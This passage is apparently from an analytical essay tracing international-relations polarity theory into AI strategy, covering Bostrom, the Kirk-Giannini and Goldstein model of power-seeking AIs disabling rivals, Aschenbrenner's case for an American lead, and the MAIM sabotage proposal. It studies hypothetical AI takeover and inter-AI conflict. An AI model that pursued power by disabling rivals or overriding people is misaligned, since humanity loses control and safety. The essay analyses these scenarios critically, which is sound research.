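One reader, diegocaleiro, replied that a project would not need to match the whole economy, because it might only have to overcome the world's armed forces, or it could steal what others produced. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold increase would leave the project smaller than those armed forces. He added that AI seemed better suited to production than to war, so a very successful company was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize everyone else's. He did allow for one other route, in which AI research suddenly became far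 more valuable than anything else and a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent.

The objection is strong if takeoff is slow, but much weaker if it is very fast. A 10,000-fold increase in productivity takes a little over thirteen doublings. If a project's productivity doubled every 18 months, this would take about twenty years, during which others could copy the project, buy from it or regulate it. If it doubled every week, this would take three months. Christiano agreed that very fast changes could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they came as a surprise, so he and Bostrom disagreed mostly about how likely such changes were.

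Grace added that an AI could become more capable than all of humanity without making anyone supreme. If a company sold copies to thousands of customers, each copy would work for its own customer, so the copies would not act as one power. The number of most advanced AI systems is therefore a poor guide to the number of powers.

### What "multipolar" came to mean

In Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, "Multipolar scenarios", Bostrom defines a multipolar outcome as a society with several competing superintelligent agencies after the transition to machine superintelligence. The chapter has little to do with great powers. In his "unipolar" outcome, a single superintelligence has formed a singleton, whereas independent states remain under unipolarity as political scientists use the term.

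Bostrom's chapter draws mainly on economics, game theory and evolutionary theory. Its first scenario, which follows Hanson's work, has little regulation, secure property rights and cheap digital minds. Because anyone can copy such a mind, wages fall to the cost of running one, which is far below what a person needs to live. Bostrom compares human workers with American horses, whose population fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s. People who own capital could become extremely rich, since capital's share of income would rise from about 30 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

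The digital minds might fare much worse. Their owners would keep copying them until each earned only enough to cover its running costs, and competition would favour whatever kind of mind worked hardest. Such minds might be unhappy, or they might eventually have no conscious experience at all. Bostrom calls that society "a Disneyland without children". Waltz and his critics had asked whether several powers would fight, but Bostrom worries here that competition could destroy everything worthwhile even if nobody fought.

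Bostrom thought a multipolar world might not last. Research after the transition might run thousands or millions of times faster, so a lead of a few days could become decisive when the next breakthrough came. Deterrence might also fail if the decision-makers were digital minds with backup copies, because an attacker could lose nine-tenths of its population and restore it at once. For Wohlstetter's problem, this means that almost any number of retaliatory weapons could get through without deterring the attacker, unless they also destroyed the backups.

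A singleton might also form by agreement. Competing powers could gain a lot from a treaty that prevented wars and arms races, but each would fear that the others would cheat. Lie detectors might help, although a leader could order subordinates to cheat in secret and then erase the memory of giving the order. The powers could instead create an agency strong enough to enforce the treaty against any of them. That agency would in effect be a singleton, unlike the Atomic Development Authority, which would have depended on a balance among states.

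Waltz expected unipolarity to give way to a balance among several powers, while Bostrom thought a multipolar world might soon give way to a singleton.

### International relations in the book's notes

Bostrom does not discuss this disagreement. In chapter 11 he says that a review of the political science and economics on how large political units become could fill a volume, and he leaves it aside. In the notes to chapter 5 he cites several studies of technology races and arms races, including work by Vally Koubi and David Lalman, and historical works on the bomb and the Baruch Plan. Elsewhere in the notes he cites Schelling on how people coordinate without communicating, and Gaddis on the damage a nuclear war would have done. The notes on decisive advantage do not cite Waltz, Wohlforth or anyone else from the debate about unipolarity.

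Bostrom recognises that a state might steal or destroy a foreign AI project, or join others in a common one. But in chapter 5 he does not consider whether weaker states would generally unite against a leader, as Waltz expected, or give up opposing it once it was strong enough, as Wohlforth expected. The answer could determine whether a project that is six months ahead keeps its lead for those six months.

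## 2015–2023: Political scientists and formal models enter AI strategy

Bostrom had approached arms races and world domination as a philosopher, and he left open how weaker states would react to a project that pulled ahead. People trained in international relations soon began to work on such questions, some in collaboration with him. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, first written in 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) asked what good policy would have to take into account if superintelligence were coming. In a 2017 talk, Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy". A year later he belonged to the new Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, which had almost a dozen members, according to the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*.

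These researchers could have brought the long argument about polarity with them. For the most part they brought other theories.

### What the political scientists brought

Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) set out a research agenda in three parts: what the technology might be able to do, how governments, companies and the public will compete over it, and what institutions they would ideally build. He named four possible sources of catastrophe. AI could make totalitarian rule very hard to overthrow, cause a war between great powers, or pursue aims that conflict with human values, and competition could force everyone to keep giving up what they valued to keep up with their rivals. Bostrom had the same worry about competition in a multipolar world, and Dafoe recommended his chapters on multipolar scenarios and decisive strategic advantage.

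Much of the agenda's discussion of security uses concepts from Cold War strategy. Dafoe asks whether AI could endanger a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, or make a crisis escalate faster than people can manage. He also asks whether it will change the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with defending. He comes close to polarity theory when he writes that "defense-biased technology makes a multipolar world more stable", but he attributes the stability to the difficulty of attacking and treats the number of powers as background. In a footnote, he discusses the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that specialised defensive AI systems would beat general ones, and points out that by the same logic, specialised attacking systems would also beat general ones.

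Zwetsloot compiled *Syllabus* (2018), a reading list on AI and international security, after running a two-week research course at Yale. It is a good guide to what newcomers to the field were supposed to learn. The main subjects are bargaining, deterrence, arms control, arms races and the diffusion of technology between countries.

Zwetsloot allowed that the older theories might not fit AI exactly. Theories of arms races usually start from the fact that weapons cost money a government would rather spend on something else. Investment in AI may pay for itself because the technology also has commercial uses, so one of the usual restraints on an arms race could be missing. Diffusion can also have opposing effects. If rivals can quickly copy an innovation, a government has less reason to pay for it, but the race stays close.

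Bargaining theory starts from the observation that war is wasteful, so there should usually be a settlement both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, the stronger has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each state 10. The stronger can expect 50 from fighting and the weaker 30. Any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

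The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states may still fight, for two main reasons. Each may have private information about its own strength and a reason to lie about it, or one may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain. If the stronger state's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent next year, the weaker state can then expect at most 20 from any settlement, so it does better to fight now for an expected 30. The stronger state could promise to be generous, but it could break the promise once it had grown stronger.

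This is the logic of preventive war, which Copeland had used to argue that a system with two great powers may be more dangerous than one with many. In bargaining theory, though, the danger comes from a rapid shift in power between two states, however many great powers there are.

Zwetsloot's list has no heading for polarity and includes nothing by Waltz, Mearsheimer or Wohlforth. It includes work by Monteiro and Jervis, but not their work on unipolarity. Monteiro appears twice, as a co-author of work on preventive war and the spread of nuclear weapons, and Jervis appears for his work on signals, misperception and the fear that one state's defences create in another. The list covers whether AI will produce one power or many through three chapters of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A student who followed the list would have learned a good deal of Cold War theory from Schelling, but met the question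 of polarity mainly in Bostrom's version. One likely reason is that by 2018 many political scientists found bargaining models more useful than the debate about the number of great powers.

### Why more spending can help attackers first and defenders later

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe asked how the offence-defence balance changes when both sides invest more in the same technology. Strategists had usually treated the balance as a property of a technology. In the paper's simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment favours the attacker while the amounts are small and the defender once they are large enough.

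Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers who later relied on this result, explain the cyber case with an example. An attacker and a defender both look for security holes in the defender's software, and an attack succeeds if it uses a hole that the defender has not found and repaired. If each has the resources to find only one hole, the defender is safe only if both find the same one, which is unlikely. If the defender has enough resources to find nearly all the holes, the attacker has few left to use.

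To see how the advantage changes, suppose the software has ten holes and each side finds each hole with the same probability, independently of the other side.

| Chance that each side finds a given hole | Average number of holes open to the attacker | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% |

In every row, attackers and defenders are equally good at searching. An AI tool that raised both from 10 to 50 per cent would help attackers, while one that raised both from 50 to 99 per cent would help defenders. We therefore need to know how many security holes AI leaves unfound, not only that it is good at finding them.

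Similar reasoning applies to a land war. A small army cannot guard all of a long border, so a somewhat larger invasion force can get through more gaps. Those gaps disappear once the defender has enough soldiers to hold the whole line.

The result depends on both sides investing at a similar rate. If only the attacker had the better tool, and found 90 per cent of the holes while the defender found 10 per cent, about eight of the ten would be open to attack. The example also keeps the number of holes fixed, whereas programmers add new ones when they change the software.

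### The polarity problem

In 2023 Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modeled Bostrom's question about leads and takeoffs, which they called the "polarity problem". They asked how likely a unipolar outcome is if at least one AI with general intelligence seeks power strategically. They used "unipolar" and "multipolar" in Bostrom's sense.

They start from the idea that the first such AI would want to disable any others that might interfere with its plans, and that later ones would expect this and try to protect themselves. The outcome then depends on whether the second AI completes its defence before the first one attacks. An "attack" here is any action that permanently disempowers an opponent that has no defence in place. The model has four quantities, all of them lengths of time:

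- Takeoff time (*T*) runs from an AI's creation until it is acting on its own goals and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (*L*) is the delay between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time (*A*) is how long it takes to plan and carry out an attack after takeoff.
- Defence time (*D*) is how long it takes to plan and complete a defence after takeoff.

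The first AI attacks at time *T* + *A*, and the second AI's defence is ready at *L* + *T* + *D*, both counted from the start of the first AI's takeoff. *T* cancels, so the outcome is unipolar whenever *A* < *L* + *D*.

Suppose an attack takes 10 days to prepare and a defence takes 4. If the second AI lags its rival by 5 days, it completes its defence one day before the attack, but if it lags by 7 days, it is one day too late. The defence must take less time to prepare than the attack, by enough to make up for the second AI's late start.

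In Bostrom's account, a long takeoff makes it more likely that several projects will go through it at the same time. In the model, the length of the takeoff makes no difference, but only because both AIs have the same takeoff time. Suppose the second AI lags by four months, an attack takes two months and a defence takes one. The first AI wins because its attack takes two months and the second AI's defence would not be ready for five. If the second AI's developers copied enough of the leader's work to shorten their own takeoff by four months, the defence would be ready after one month and the attack would fail. Hanson had expected software to spread in roughly this way.

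Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to turn guesses about them into a probability. The simpler method requires only a guess about which of the three times is longest. If the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack, the first AI must win. If the attack takes longest, the result depends on whether the lag and the defence together take longer than the attack. In their example, someone expects the lag to last months and attacks and defences to take days, with a defence taking about half as long as an attack.

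| Order, from longest to shortest | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Unipolar |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Unipolar |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Unipolar |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Unipolar |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Either |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Either |

The first four rows add up to 0.92, so the true figure is between 0.92 and 1, depending on the last two rows. But 0.90 of the 0.92 comes from the assumption that the lag will probably be the longest of the three times. Someone who expected rivals to be days apart would get a very different number.

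The second method gives each time a normal distribution (a bell curve). One of their cases has a mean lag of 15 (standard deviation 3), a mean attack time of 30 (3) and a mean defence time of 3 (1), and they report a probability of about 0.003 for a unipolar outcome. This is correct if the three times are independent. *L* + *D* − *A* then has a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of √(9 + 1 + 9), or about 4.36. The first AI wins only if this sum is above zero, which is 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of that is about 0.003.

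The low probability of a unipolar outcome depends heavily on the lag's assumed standard deviation. Raising it from 3 to 10 would increase the probability to about 13 per cent. Bostrom's six Cold War lags had a standard deviation about as large as their mean, so a forecaster relying on them could not justify a standard deviation of only a fifth of the mean.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also argue provisionally that unipolar outcomes are likely, partly because cybersecurity research suggests that attack is easier than defence. However, they rely on the part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's result that covers small investments. An AI capable of disabling all its rivals could presumably search its own software for vulnerabilities very thoroughly, and at that level of effort the same result favours defenders.

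### What the model assumes

The simple version of the model rests on eight assumptions:

1. The first AI can only attack or pursue other goals, and the second can only defend or pursue other goals.
2. Each attacks or defends as soon as it can.
3. Each knows which of them is ahead.
4. There are only two AIs.
5. An attack always succeeds against an AI without a completed defence, and always fails against one that has it.
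6. There is only one round.
7. Each AI chooses without knowing what the other has chosen.
8. The AIs cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

It also treats each AI as a single agent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein drop the first four assumptions in turn.

Without the second, an AI weighs gains and losses, as in Waltz's argument about nuclear deterrence, and attacks only if it expects to gain. Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to it, a failed one 10 and not attacking 20. It then attacks if its chance of success is above about 11 per cent. If a failed attack were worth −60, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent.

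Waltz thought a failed attack on a nuclear power would be catastrophic for the attacker. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mostly consider milder penalties, such as lost trade, though they allow for other kinds of retaliation, so they conclude that the first AI will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. In their model, an attack either disempowers the victim permanently or fails, so Wohlstetter's question of what the victim could still do after an attack does not arise. If an AI defeated a government but left it with working missile submarines, the model would understate the risk to the attacker.

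When either AI may attack, the trailing one rarely has a good reason to. It would win only if *L* + *A* < *D*, and it would have no defence against the leader's attack while preparing its own. An AI that does not know whether it is ahead faces the same danger, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect uncertainty about which AI is leading to make every AI more likely to defend itself.

Schelling's householder and burglar faced a similar uncertainty, which made each more likely to shoot. But they could protect themselves only by shooting first, while an AI in the model can build a defence that works against every later attack. If no such defence exists, hiding the AIs' positions from them could increase the danger.

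In this model, a unipolar outcome is harder to create with more than two AIs, because the leader has to defeat all the others. It has to divide its resources among several attacks, and if the AIs differ in design, a weakness in one may not exist in the others. More projects also tend to mean a shorter lag between the first and the second. Deutsch and Singer had also favoured larger numbers, but their reason was that each power would have less attention for any one rival.

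Some of the proposed ways to prevent a unipolar outcome work only under certain conditions. One is to limit the AIs' access to resources, so that attacks and defences both take longer while the lag stays the same. In their example, the attack time *A* is 100, the defence time *D* is 50 and the lag *L* is 51, so the attack finishes at 100, just before the defence is ready at 101. If scarcity makes both take 50 per cent longer, the attack finishes at 150 and the defence is ready at 126. Any slowdown of more than 2 per cent would be enough. But this works only if an attack takes longer than a defence. If defence takes longer, as their reading of the cybersecurity research suggests, the attacker wins however much both sides slow down.

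They have more confidence in measures that would change an AI's goals or beliefs. Developers could give it goals that it can largely achieve without defeating its rivals, have it place much less weight on the distant future, or limit its information about its opponents.

Of the assumptions they keep, the fifth may be the least realistic. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant part of the time in war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest a formula that allows for this, in which the leader's chance of winning is *C*₁^*m* / (*C*₁^*m* + *C*₂^*m*). *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the computing power that the leader and its rival use in the conflict, and *m* measures how strongly an advantage in computing power affects the outcome. A leader that uses twice as much as its rival wins 67 per cent of the time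 if *m* is 1, and 89 per cent if *m* is 3. They accept that the shape of the takeoff would then matter after all, since it affects how far ahead the leader is when the fighting starts.

They defend the eighth assumption with Fearon's two reasons for war. AIs might hide their strength from one another, and a leader that had accepted concessions could still attack afterwards. The model seems never to have been finished, and Kirk-Giannini's profile on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, still lists it as a draft. In a separate paper, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies bargaining theory to conflict between AI and people. He argues that both of Fearon's problems are especially likely there, partly because people find it hard to measure what an AI can do or interpret how it works.

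### Would several AIs be safer?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a multipolar outcome because some of the AIs would probably be aligned, meaning that their values would match humanity's. If each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, humanity has about a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome when one AI defeats all the others. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned.

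How much this helps depends on how many aligned AIs it takes to protect people from the others. The table assumes ten AIs, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned.

| Aligned AIs needed, out of ten | Chance of having enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.2% |

Ten AIs are safer than one if humanity needs only one or two of them to be aligned, but more dangerous if it needs three. The contrast is sharper with a hundred AIs, where the chance that at least five are aligned is about 98 per cent and the chance that at least twenty are is about 0.2 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise that humanity would need a "critical mass" of aligned AIs but do not estimate its size.

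They also suggest that people could survive the way small states do, as junior members of a coalition. Small states usually offer their allies something, such as bases, votes or trade. It is not obvious what people could offer a group of superintelligent machines that could do everything better.

The chances in the table would be quite different if the AIs were not independent. Developers who use similar methods may all succeed in aligning their systems or all fail. In the extreme case, there is a 10 per cent chance that every AI is aligned and a 90 per cent chance that none is, so ten AIs are no safer than one. Greater variety among AIs would reduce this problem, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that it could also make them harder to align by the same method.

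Their own main worry is that several AIs might fight one another for a long time, with humanity as a "civilian casualty". A single AI would pose a one-time risk, whereas a lasting rivalry would put people at risk every year. Suppose there are ten AIs, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned, and one aligned AI is enough to protect humanity. Humanity then starts with a 65 per cent chance of survival, but each year of rivalry carries a 1 per cent risk of a war that destroys it. After about 186 years, the chance of survival has fallen to 10 per cent, the same as with a single AI. If two aligned AIs are needed, this takes about 97 years. Having several AIs compares much better if the risk declines as they learn to live together.

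The model gives little reason to expect such a decline. Its AIs cannot bargain, and the first will almost always attack unless failure would leave it much worse off. Most of its multipolar outcomes would therefore follow a failed attack, and the survivors would be enemies with no way to make a reliable agreement. Lasting conflict seems most likely in that kind of multipolar world. The case for preferring several AIs would be stronger if they could make and keep agreements.

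The online essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers what happens if people learn to make AIs obey them. It suggests that humanity could then survive only if there were few superintelligences, perhaps a handful belonging to a few governments. Each additional AI would add another owner who might start a war, without making it more likely that at least one AI was on humanity's side.

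In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to the field's focus on how a single AI might go wrong. In one of his scenarios, companies hand more and more of their management and production to AI systems, and competition among them gradually uses up resources that people need to survive, although no AI sets out to seize power. Aligning each system with its owner would not necessarily prevent this, because the harm would come from the way the companies and their systems interact.

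## 2024–2026: AI rivalry between the United States and China in Cold War terms

The AIs in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model belong to no country, but from 2024 on, many people who wrote about a lead in AI were thinking of the United States and China, and they often took the Cold War as their guide. Some wanted the United States to be as far ahead as it was in 1945, while others hoped for a standoff like that of the later Cold War.

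### The case for an American lead

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about the coming decade. He expected superintelligence to bring an overwhelming military advantage and argued that the United States had to reach it well before China.

He wanted the lead partly for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can use part of it to make its systems safe. For example, American developers could stop for six months to check their work if they led by two years, but not if they led by two months. With a healthy lead, the United States could also negotiate from strength and oversee an international safety regime.

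Aschenbrenner cited the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons as a precedent. In his account, the United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they accepted rules against building bombs, and it backed the offer with military power. He called this "the only path that's been shown to work".

But the nuclear rules were a bargain between rivals. The Soviet Union helped draft the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and kept its arsenal, and China kept its own when it joined in 1992. Even as the only superpower, the United States could not get India and Pakistan to join, or stop them from testing bombs in 1998. The treaty is good evidence that two hostile powers can agree to keep a weapon from others. Aschenbrenner needed a case in which one power made its main rival accept limits, and the closest attempt, the Baruch Plan, failed.

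He also compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. Gubrud had already warned against drawing lessons from that war. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, whereas China has about 500 warheads.

In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Amodei defended American controls on the export of advanced computer chips. If China could not get millions of chips, he wrote, the world would be "unipolar" at least for a time, because only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models. He was not sure this would last, but he thought a temporary lead might become durable because AI can help build better AI.

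Amodei took his term from descriptions of the world after 1991, but he used it differently from both political scientists and Bostrom. His "unipole" is a group of allied countries, and Waltz had refused to count even the European Union as a pole because it could not act as a unit. It is not a singleton either, because China would remain a sovereign state with nuclear weapons. A monopoly on one technology over a rival that is still a great power looks more like the American position in 1945–49, which Monteiro does not count as unipolar.

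### What a lead could buy

International relations offers several reasons to doubt both arguments. One comes from power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski introduced in 1958. According to this theory, major war is most likely when a rising state becomes as powerful as the dominant one. Its supporters attribute the First World War to Germany's rise as a challenger to Britain and France.

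Strictly applied, the theory partly supports Aschenbrenner. A very large American lead should be safe, because China could not hope to win a war. The period before that would be dangerous, because China would still be strong enough to fight and could see that it soon would not be, which is Copeland's condition for preventive war. Other states might react too. Aschenbrenner called his view "AGI realism", but a realist who followed Waltz would have expected these states to side with China against the United States, and would have planned for it. Wohlforth would have expected them to give up once the American lead was large enough.

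Another reason for doubt is that the United States could dictate little to other countries even when it was far ahead of them all. It withdrew from Somalia in the 1990s after taking casualties. It spent about $2.3 trillion on the war in Afghanistan, a country with less than a thousandth of its economic output, and the Taliban returned to power in 2021. American influence has also depended on trade, alliances and institutions that others found useful. If the United States gave these up to win a race, it might have little left except the threat of force.

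The best reply is that these were limits of will, not of power. The United States could have committed far more to Afghanistan, but its voters did not think the war was worth it. Superintelligence might make intervention much easier, and a government that believed human survival was at stake would accept greater sacrifices. There might also be a sharp threshold between very capable AI and superintelligence. If so, the first state to cross it might be able to stop the rest from following, and it would matter a great deal which state crossed first.

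This reply works only if the United States gains its advantage before China reacts. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. The plan also requires an American government that wants a safety regime. They found that the Trump administration wanted "global AI dominance" but showed little concern about whether a superintelligence would share human aims. An American monopoly could also help someone become a dictator in the United States.

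Some who accept most of this criticism still see no point in opposing the race, because both American parties support it, and would rather work for small improvements in safety. That may be good political advice, but bipartisan support doesn't make the race safer.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A commission of the US Congress had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI. Partly in response, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a standoff instead in March 2025. Three Americans wrote it: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

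They thought such a project would fail to achieve its own aims. Satellites could easily spot a giant computing centre in the American desert, and missiles could destroy it. A large share of its researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. They also did not expect China to wait passively for the United States either to dictate terms or to lose control of the technology.

From this they derived "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The reasoning has five steps:

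1. A state tries to build superintelligence before anyone else.
2. Its rivals find out, through spying or inspection.
3. They conclude that they are in danger whatever happens. If the project succeeds they will be at its mercy, and if its builders lose control of the AI, everyone will be at risk.
4. They sabotage the project, using no more force than they need.
5. Because every state can foresee this, none makes a serious attempt to dominate the others.

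Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on the possible attacks and how serious each one is, as nuclear powers did with steps towards nuclear war.

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages; hacking their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model; corrupting its training data; making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code; disabling a data centre's cooling or power |
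| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centres; threatening targets unrelated to AI |

For this to work, rivals must know where the large data centres are and whether each one is running a public chatbot or creating a dangerous new model. The most worrying sign would be AI systems doing AI research with no people involved. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, one undisclosed flaw in the messaging program Slack or in the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They also think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. In the longer run, an AI inspector might examine a rival's code and report only whether the rival had broken the rules, so that no secrets leaked.

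They consider the threat credible because sabotage is much easier than defence. Surface data centres cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction, and even a finished underground centre would be exposed to hackers and disloyal employees.

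They call their plan the "Multipolar Strategy", although it is mainly about two countries, which a political scientist would call a bipolar world. Their influences are much clearer than Bostrom's were. They describe the plan as an adaptation of Cold War deterrence, nonproliferation and containment, and their account of rivalry starts, as neorealism does, from a system "with no central authority".

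### How far the parallel with MAD goes

In both MAD and MAIM, each side is safer if it remains vulnerable to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to limit their missile defences, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise want states to agree not to harden their data centres. They would also place them far from cities, as both superpowers did with many of their missile silos.

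But under MAD, a country that can retaliate after an attack can safely wait, whereas under MAIM waiting is dangerous because sabotage has to come before the rival finishes. A government that suspects its rival will make a breakthrough next month has a reason to act this month. Schelling had warned about this kind of pressure to strike first.

The trigger is also much less clear. A nuclear attack on a city is unmistakable, but a dangerous training run may look much like an ordinary one. And sabotage mostly denies a state the AI it was trying to build, whereas nuclear retaliation destroys the country. A state that loses a project to hackers can try again with better security.

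Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge, but they also recommend attacks that leave few traces. Training runs are hard to predict, so the victim of secret sabotage may blame a software fault. The sabotage could then delay a project, but it would not deter anyone from starting the next one.

Whether a state would carry out its threat depends on how it weighs the danger of a rival's project against the risk of war. Let *p* be the chance that the project will end in domination or disaster, *r* the chance that an attack stops it, and *q* the chance that the attack starts a major war. If the war would be as bad as domination or disaster, attacking makes sense when *r* × *p* is greater than *q*. Suppose a cyberattack has a 30 per cent chance of working and a 2 per cent chance of starting a war. It is then worth trying once *p* is above about 7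 per cent. A missile strike with a 90 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of starting a war requires a *p* above about 33 per cent, so a government would order the cyberattack more readily even though it is less likely to work.

Critics have concentrated on this weakness. One reply, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, is *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). Rendall and colleagues, who cite it, doubt that cyberattacks would be enough and find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way, they think a government might risk war, as Kennedy did over the missiles in Cuba.

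The original proposal contains a partial answer. It argues that missile strikes would probably be unnecessary, because a determined state has so many other ways to interfere, and that a state could threaten targets unrelated to AI. The first point assumes that AI companies will not become much better at security. The second returns the contest to ordinary threats between nuclear powers, where each side must convince the other that it would risk a war.

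The precedents are also less encouraging than they appear. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes (he mostly proposed an ultimatum) and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither led to an attack. Their example of successful sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

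The pace of AI progress also affects whether a country that is behind would attack the leader. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior national security officials, compares two cases. If AI improves gradually, the country that is behind has little reason to attack, because it would lose more from a war than from falling slightly further back. If AI improves abruptly and gives the leader a decisive advantage, the country that is behind has a much stronger reason. Both cases are a problem for MAIM, because the country that is behind may never find a moment that justifies an attack if progress is gradual, and may not have time to attack if it is abrupt.

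### Would AI end nuclear deterrence?

Aschenbrenner's argument and MAIM both assume that superintelligence might let one state overcome another's nuclear weapons. In September 2025, political scientists examined that assumption in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

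Fearon, whose theory of bargaining had shaped earlier work on AI, argued there that even a very advanced AI would probably not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. That involves thousands of uncertain steps, and no one can rehearse the whole attack. If the attack took 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37 per cent. An attacker could improve the odds with backups, but the defender could make the task harder with decoys.

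The defender could also smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities or leave them on the seabed. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy vessel could hunt them.

If Fearon is right, economic strength will matter less than Amodei and Aschenbrenner suppose. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7 per cent the size of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A country whose economy had doubled through AI would be a stronger wrestler, but it would still have the same number of cities to lose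 in a nuclear war. Waltz had reached a similar view by 1988.

Fearon's argument is stronger against specific claims, such as a perfect missile defence, than against an AI whose abilities nobody can foresee. He doubts that discussing such an AI is worthwhile, because if we may imagine it having whatever powers we like, no policy can protect us. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and borrow a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. Fearon also sets aside the danger of AI acting on its own, saying that he has no considered view about it.

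OpenAI's paper describes a greater risk to submarines. In its scenario, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines had entered service, the field would have made a century's progress. Fearon would answer that someone must still build, install and maintain the sensors, and that faster research alone would not speed up that work. But countermeasures would face the same delays, so the outcome would depend on which side could turn new knowledge into working equipment sooner.

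Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders might believe a disarming strike was possible even if it were not. He suggests that a state could discourage attacks on its AI projects by hardening or hiding them, by threatening to retaliate, or by reassuring its rivals. Hardening or hiding the projects would make the standoff less stable, however, because MAIM depends on their being vulnerable to sabotage.

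The collection by Kreps and colleagues also includes a disagreement about how fast AI should be developed. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long approach to advanced AI, when no government knows what its rivals have. She points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, and concludes that faster and more open development might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks speed itself is dangerous because companies already shorten their safety tests to keep up with one another. Kreps expected advanced AI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.

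Kreps's case depends on a moderate amount of openness, which she assumes, but a race gives each side reasons for secrecy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that inspectors could not easily supply the missing information, because military and civilian AI are often the same thing and checking one would mean seeing a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that makes military systems recognisably different, for example through separate hardware. This would help arms control, but it would not solve the problem for MAIM, since a civilian laboratory might be the first to build a superintelligence.

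### When a pause serves a country's interest

Hendrycks and colleagues dismissed a voluntary pause in AI development as unrealistic, because each side would fear that the other was continuing in secret. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) used game theory to show that a selfish government might still choose to pause.

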